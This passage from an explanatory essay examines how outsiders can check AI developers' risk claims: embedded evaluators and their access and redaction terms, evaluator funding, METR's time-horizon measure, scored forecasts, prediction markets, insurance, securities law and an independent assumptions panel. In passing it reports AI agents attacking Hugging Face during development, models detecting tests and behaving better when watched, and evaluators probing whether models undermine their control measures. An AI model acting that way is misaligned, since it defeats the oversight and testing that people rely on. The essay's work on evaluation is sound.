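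A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo and Transluce have described their terms in the most detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing, by Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk team | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
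| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reports that Anthropic has no veto, so it can't simply block a bad finding. But a company that can redact the evidence can still leave readers with a conclusion they can't check, as happened in November, when most of METR's evidence was redacted.

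OpenAI's terms are tighter. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its six evaluators will look for signs that models try to undermine the measures that control them. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can disclose any refusal to confirm. Mowshowitz reports these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the programme fell well short of Altman's promise.

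Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees, who "tell you what you're missing" (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

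*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will test at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it, so if that model deceived its testers, the public would not hear about it from Transluce. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would still get the full findings. Transluce will also publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, which should help readers judge what the six-week pilot could have revealed.

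The restriction on internal models matters because some failures happen long before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) makes this argument, citing an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose so early in development that a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Models can also detect that they are being tested and behave better than usual. An evaluator who can read training records has some chance of catching both problems.

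### Who pays the evaluator?

METR takes no payment for any of its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce isn't accepting money for its pilot either. Anthropic does pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, but when it announced the arrangement, it also said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

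An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports Anthropic on this. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied factories that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its auditor, and the reported readings clustered just below the legal limit. The researchers then assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the central fund may not explain all of the improvement.

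An evaluator that refuses payment isn't necessarily an effective check on a developer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't one, because it is small, some of its staff have close friends at AI companies (as METR itself disclosed), and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers, and a bank can't ask them to leave.

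I think Gyges is right about authority but too dismissive of what METR has achieved without it.

METR still published a conclusion that embarrassed Anthropic five days before the company announced it had met its threshold. Goodfire is a harder case because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI had reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down, but Mowshowitz thought its assessment looked a lot like contract work.

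### Evidence before audits

An auditor needs a claim specific enough to be proven wrong. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026) argues that developers rarely make such claims about losing control of AI, and that their public statements are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. If a company rates a risk "low" without a number or an agreed method, an auditor can confirm that the company followed its own process but not that the risk is low. Cotra therefore wants companies and evaluators to produce and publish much more evidence first.

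Published evidence would let competitors copy safety methods that work, and would let scientists with no stake in a company join the debate. It would also expose weak evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell a rigorous investigation from a lenient one, so a developer could hire the most lenient evaluator. Publishing evidence would make the proponent's own employer easier to criticise, which is a reason to give her argument more weight.

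A developer can control much of an outside check even when it cooperates. Early in 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that produced its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Cotra recalls in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) that every question METR sent had to be obviously connected to the risk of misaligned AI. METR couldn't ask a company to describe its training in detail and then follow up on anything odd. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group within METR could discuss all of them. When the rest of METR's peers finally saw the material, they raised many new considerations.

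One objection to full publication is that it would give away trade secrets and perhaps help dangerous competitors. Cotra accepts that evaluators must leave some things out, and METR did not share the prompts or code from its Hugging Face investigation. A sensible compromise is to publish the evidence for the claims that matter most to a threshold decision and allow the rest to stay private. METR's heavily redacted November assessment did not meet that standard.

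### Measuring progress from outside

An outsider with no access can still test models after their release. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, works like this:

1. People with suitable skills attempt a set of tasks, and METR records how long each one takes them.
2. An AI model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

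A developer that claimed its progress had doubled while its models' time horizon stayed on the old trend would need to explain the discrepancy. The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a similar check using a broader set of tests.

Developers can make their own versions of these measures, and small choices greatly affect the results. Anthropic's version of the Epoch index includes internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. When it announced Mythos in April 2026, the company compared its pace of progress on the index before and after a chosen break in the trend. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. Moving the break to Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos, made the increase 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. Anthropic published both results, but a company that wanted to look fast or slow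 could have published only the one that suited it. An outside body could prevent this by fixing the break and the list of benchmarks before the scores come in.

A developer's own figures can be less impressive than outsiders' estimates. OpenAI and Google have released data on how long a task their AI can handle in real internal work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that the task lengths outsiders extrapolated from METR's chart, at an 80% success rate, were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Real work is messier than a benchmark, so the two kinds of figure measure different things. But anyone who used the chart to predict what AI can do inside these companies would have greatly overestimated its abilities.

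METR has begun to measure messier work too. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they kept improving on tasks that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to other work.

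Measuring the best models is getting harder, partly because they can do nearly everything in the old tests. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress, so a developer's estimate could be about ten months ahead of METR's central estimate or five months behind it without clearly contradicting METR.

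Longer tasks would help, but people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that paying two specialists to attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would use 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. A large developer could easily afford this, but if it paid, the outside check would depend on its money.

The units used to measure AI progress are also a problem. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like those on a thermometer. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an example in METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A model series that took a year for each step would seem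 to progress at a constant pace while actually speeding up.

This is a problem for a policy with a threshold at a doubled pace. But some results are more reliable than others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the human testers took and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the time horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Outside tests are therefore better for checking claims about long-term trends than claims about exactly how capable one model is.

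### Forecasts with a score

If a developer registers its forecasts in advance, with probabilities and exact definitions, anyone can score them later. The usual method is the Brier score:

score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance to an event that doesn't happen scores (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81. If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01.

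The table shows why this rewards honesty. Suppose a developer privately believes that an event has a 60% chance.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score the developer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

The developer gets the best expected score by stating what it believes. Exaggerating adds a penalty equal to the square of the exaggeration, so exaggerating by 10 points adds only 0.01 to the expected score, while exaggerating by 30 points adds 0.09. Scoring therefore discourages large exaggerations much more than small ones, and a company about to sell shares might accept a slightly worse score in return for a better headline.

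Exposing a bias takes a fair number of forecasts. If a developer gives 90% to each of ten independent events and only seven happen, it may just have been unlucky, since an accurate forecaster would do that badly about 7% of the time. If only 14 out of 20 happen, that chance falls to about 1%. A developer that wrote its own questions could fill the list with near-certainties, so outsiders should write the questions and put the same ones to every company.

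In January 2026, Cotra publicly forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance to anything above roughly 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. If the final figure is above 40 hours, the 20% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.64. Because she had written down the numbers, she couldn't quietly reinterpret her forecast, as Amodei did with his about the share of code that AI would write.

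Her example also shows that a registered forecast can be hard to score. With an interval as wide as 5.3 to 66 hours, a scorer may not be able to tell whether a model has passed 40 hours. The forecast therefore has to specify whose estimate counts and what happens if METR changes its tasks.

### Panels and prediction markets

An organiser can ask outside experts the same questions and publish their answers beside the developer's. The comparison would expose optimism that comes from working at the company, but not an error the experts share, such as the very low odds that the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 panel gave AI of succeeding in a school mathematics contest. Prizes for accuracy motivate careful work only on questions that resolve fairly soon, so a panel should also forecast events within the next year and publish each member's record on them.

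In a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If a contract costs 30 cents, traders as a group give the event roughly a 30% chance. Traders lose their own money when they are wrong. A developer's employees might also trade on what they know, which would make the price more accurate even if their employer or the law forbids such trading.

But a market with few traders can be wrong for a long time. If only a few thousand dollars' worth of contracts change hands, a company or an enthusiastic fan can move the price cheaply. Someone who notices may stand to make too little from correcting the price to bother.

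Prediction markets are less reliable over long horizons. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens within ten years costs 5 cents, but a trader is sure the true chance is 2%. She can bet against the event for 95 cents and expect to get back 98 cents on average. That is a return of about 0.3% a year, when a government bond might pay 4%. Unless the market pays interest on her stake, she will buy the bond, and the price will stay too high. For a disaster that would kill everyone, the price would be too low whatever traders believed, because no winner could collect. Markets are therefore most useful for dated, near-term claims, such as whether a developer will announce a certain capability by June.

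### Can insurers price the risk?

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so its incentive is the opposite of a developer's. Outsiders can also use its premium to estimate the risk. If an insurer charges $50 million a year for $5 billion of cover and keeps half the premium for expenses and profit, it expects to pay out $25 million a year, which implies about a 0.5% yearly chance of a total loss. A developer that rated the same risk "very low" could then explain why it disagreed.

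Insurers have little past experience of AI disasters. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has required insurers for years to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. For example, the Treasury could describe an AI-driven attack that shuts down hospital software across several states for two weeks, and ask every insurer what it would have to pay. Their answers would show how large the loss might be and who would bear it.

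The exercise would not show how likely the attack is, and it would miss uninsured harm. Still, a developer's risk report would be easier to judge if someone else supplied the scenario and the size of the loss.

Gabriel Weil, writing on the same website as Carpenter, would go further and require developers to buy liability insurance. He argues that letting developers choose their own safety auditors creates a conflict of interest, while an insurer has its own capital at stake. That is an advantage, but selection could weaken it. Developers would tend to buy from the insurer with the lowest premium, which may be the one that has underestimated the risk most, as with the ten road firms.

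The AI insurance on sale at the start of 2026 mostly covered ordinary failures. Since 2018, Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has insured companies against AI tools that perform worse than promised. Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for claims over faulty chatbots and similar products. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

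Insurers have good reason to be cautious about covering AI. House fires in different cities are mostly independent, but thousands of businesses may rely on the same AI model, and one fault could produce claims from all of them at once. The worst disasters would also bankrupt the insurer, which can lose no more than its capital, however much harm occurs. Premiums can therefore serve as a check on developers' estimates of moderate losses, but they provide much less information about the risk of an AI takeover.

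### What shareholders can sue over

US law treats a company's forecasts more strictly when it first sells shares to the public. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 normally protects a listed company's forward-looking statements if the company labels them as such and adds meaningful warnings, or if the investors suing can't show that the company knew they were false. This protection doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Investors who bought the shares can also sue the company over a materially false statement in its offering documents without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

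So Anthropic had unusually strong legal reasons to be careful in its prospectus. It has since completed its share sale, and its later forecasts can qualify for the protection. Even a prospectus doesn't guarantee accuracy, because courts may excuse a forecast that came with specific enough warnings.

Companies can also be liable for statements of opinion. In a 2015 case involving the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court ruled that a sincerely held opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. Suppose an AI developer stated in its prospectus that it believed its acceleration factor was below 2, but left out that its own analysts thought a higher figure plausible. Investors might be able to argue that the statement was misleading. But they would also need to have lost money, and news of faster progress would probably have raised the share price.

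Securities law is limited as a check mainly because it works best against errors that make shares look too valuable. People who own no shares can't use it, even if a dangerous model might harm them. Investors also have at most three years after the offering to bring this kind of claim, so nobody who bought shares in late 2026 can wait to see whether a forecast for 2030 comes true.

### A second figure in a risk report

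Besides the usual estimate of what a pension plan owes, American actuaries must now report what it would owe if it held only very safe bonds. A risk report could similarly include a second estimate that uses the developer's data but assumptions the developer did not choose.

Consider filters that block requests for help with biological weapons. Suppose people make 1,000 dangerous requests a month. All the numbers here are invented.

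| | Developer's figure | Second figure |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests blocked while the filters work | 99.5% | 98% |
| Time when the filters don't work | None | One month a year |
| Dangerous requests that get through in a year | 60 | 1,220 |

With the developer's assumptions, 0.5% of 12,000 requests get through, which is 60. With the outside assumptions, 2% of 11,000 requests get through in the first eleven months, which is 220, and all 1,000 get through in the twelfth month, when there are no filters. That makes 1,220, about 20 times as many, and most of the difference comes from the month without filters. The developer could reply that its filters are much more reliable, but it would have to say so openly and give evidence, and readers would probably want a lot of evidence after Anthropic's eleven-month gap.

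A second figure would not always be more alarming than the first. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions, so a developer that chose the assumptions for its second figure could easily keep both figures below 2. Someone else has to set those assumptions before the results are known.

An independent panel could do this, much as Chile's experts set the long-term copper price. It might work as follows:

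1. A regulator or a pooled fund appoints seven members, none of whom works for a developer, owns its shares or takes its money.
2. Every quarter, each member publishes an assumption for each item, such as how many days a year a filter is likely to be out of action.
3. The panel's figure is the median, so one extreme answer can't move it far.
4. Every developer runs its own data through the same assumptions and publishes the result beside its own estimate.
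5. An embedded evaluator checks the calculation and the data.

Suppose the seven members expect filters to be out of action for 3, 10, 20, 30, 45, 60 and 330 days a year, and the member who answered 330 did so because they were thinking of Anthropic's gap. The median is 30 days, but that one estimate raises the average to 71.

The panel would need to set every assumption that matters, because a developer could otherwise be overly optimistic in the ones it still controls. In 2024, for example, Chile's government overestimated its revenue through tax forecasts that the country's expert panels don't make. The panel would also depend on developers for much of its information, and a standard assumption would be unfair to a developer with unusually good safeguards. That developer could argue in the text that its safeguards are better, and readers would still have a number they could compare across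 companies.

Publishing the number may not change what anybody does, since pension boards kept their old assumptions. A company's policy could require it to act on the second figure through a rule like the output floor for banks. If a developer had to plan for at least 72.5% of the second figure, it would prepare for about 885 dangerous requests getting through, not 60. The policy could instead treat a threshold as met when either figure crosses it, which would be simpler but would trigger more false alarms.

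### Does any law require this?

In 2025, California and New York passed laws on the most advanced AI, but neither law requires a second estimate or an independent panel. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about that much every eight minutes. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, so it targets strategic misrepresentation and does not penalize most sincere optimism.

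The European Union published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level their models have reached so far, and to explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They may take outside forecasts into account but don't have to.

California's SB 813 proposed that private verification organisations certify developers, which would create an outside judge but not a common set of assumptions. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations, but would not set binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Such a regulator would be well suited to host a panel.

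METR already has the data to calculate a second acceleration factor, so Anthropic could publish METR's number beside its own in its next risk report without waiting for a law.
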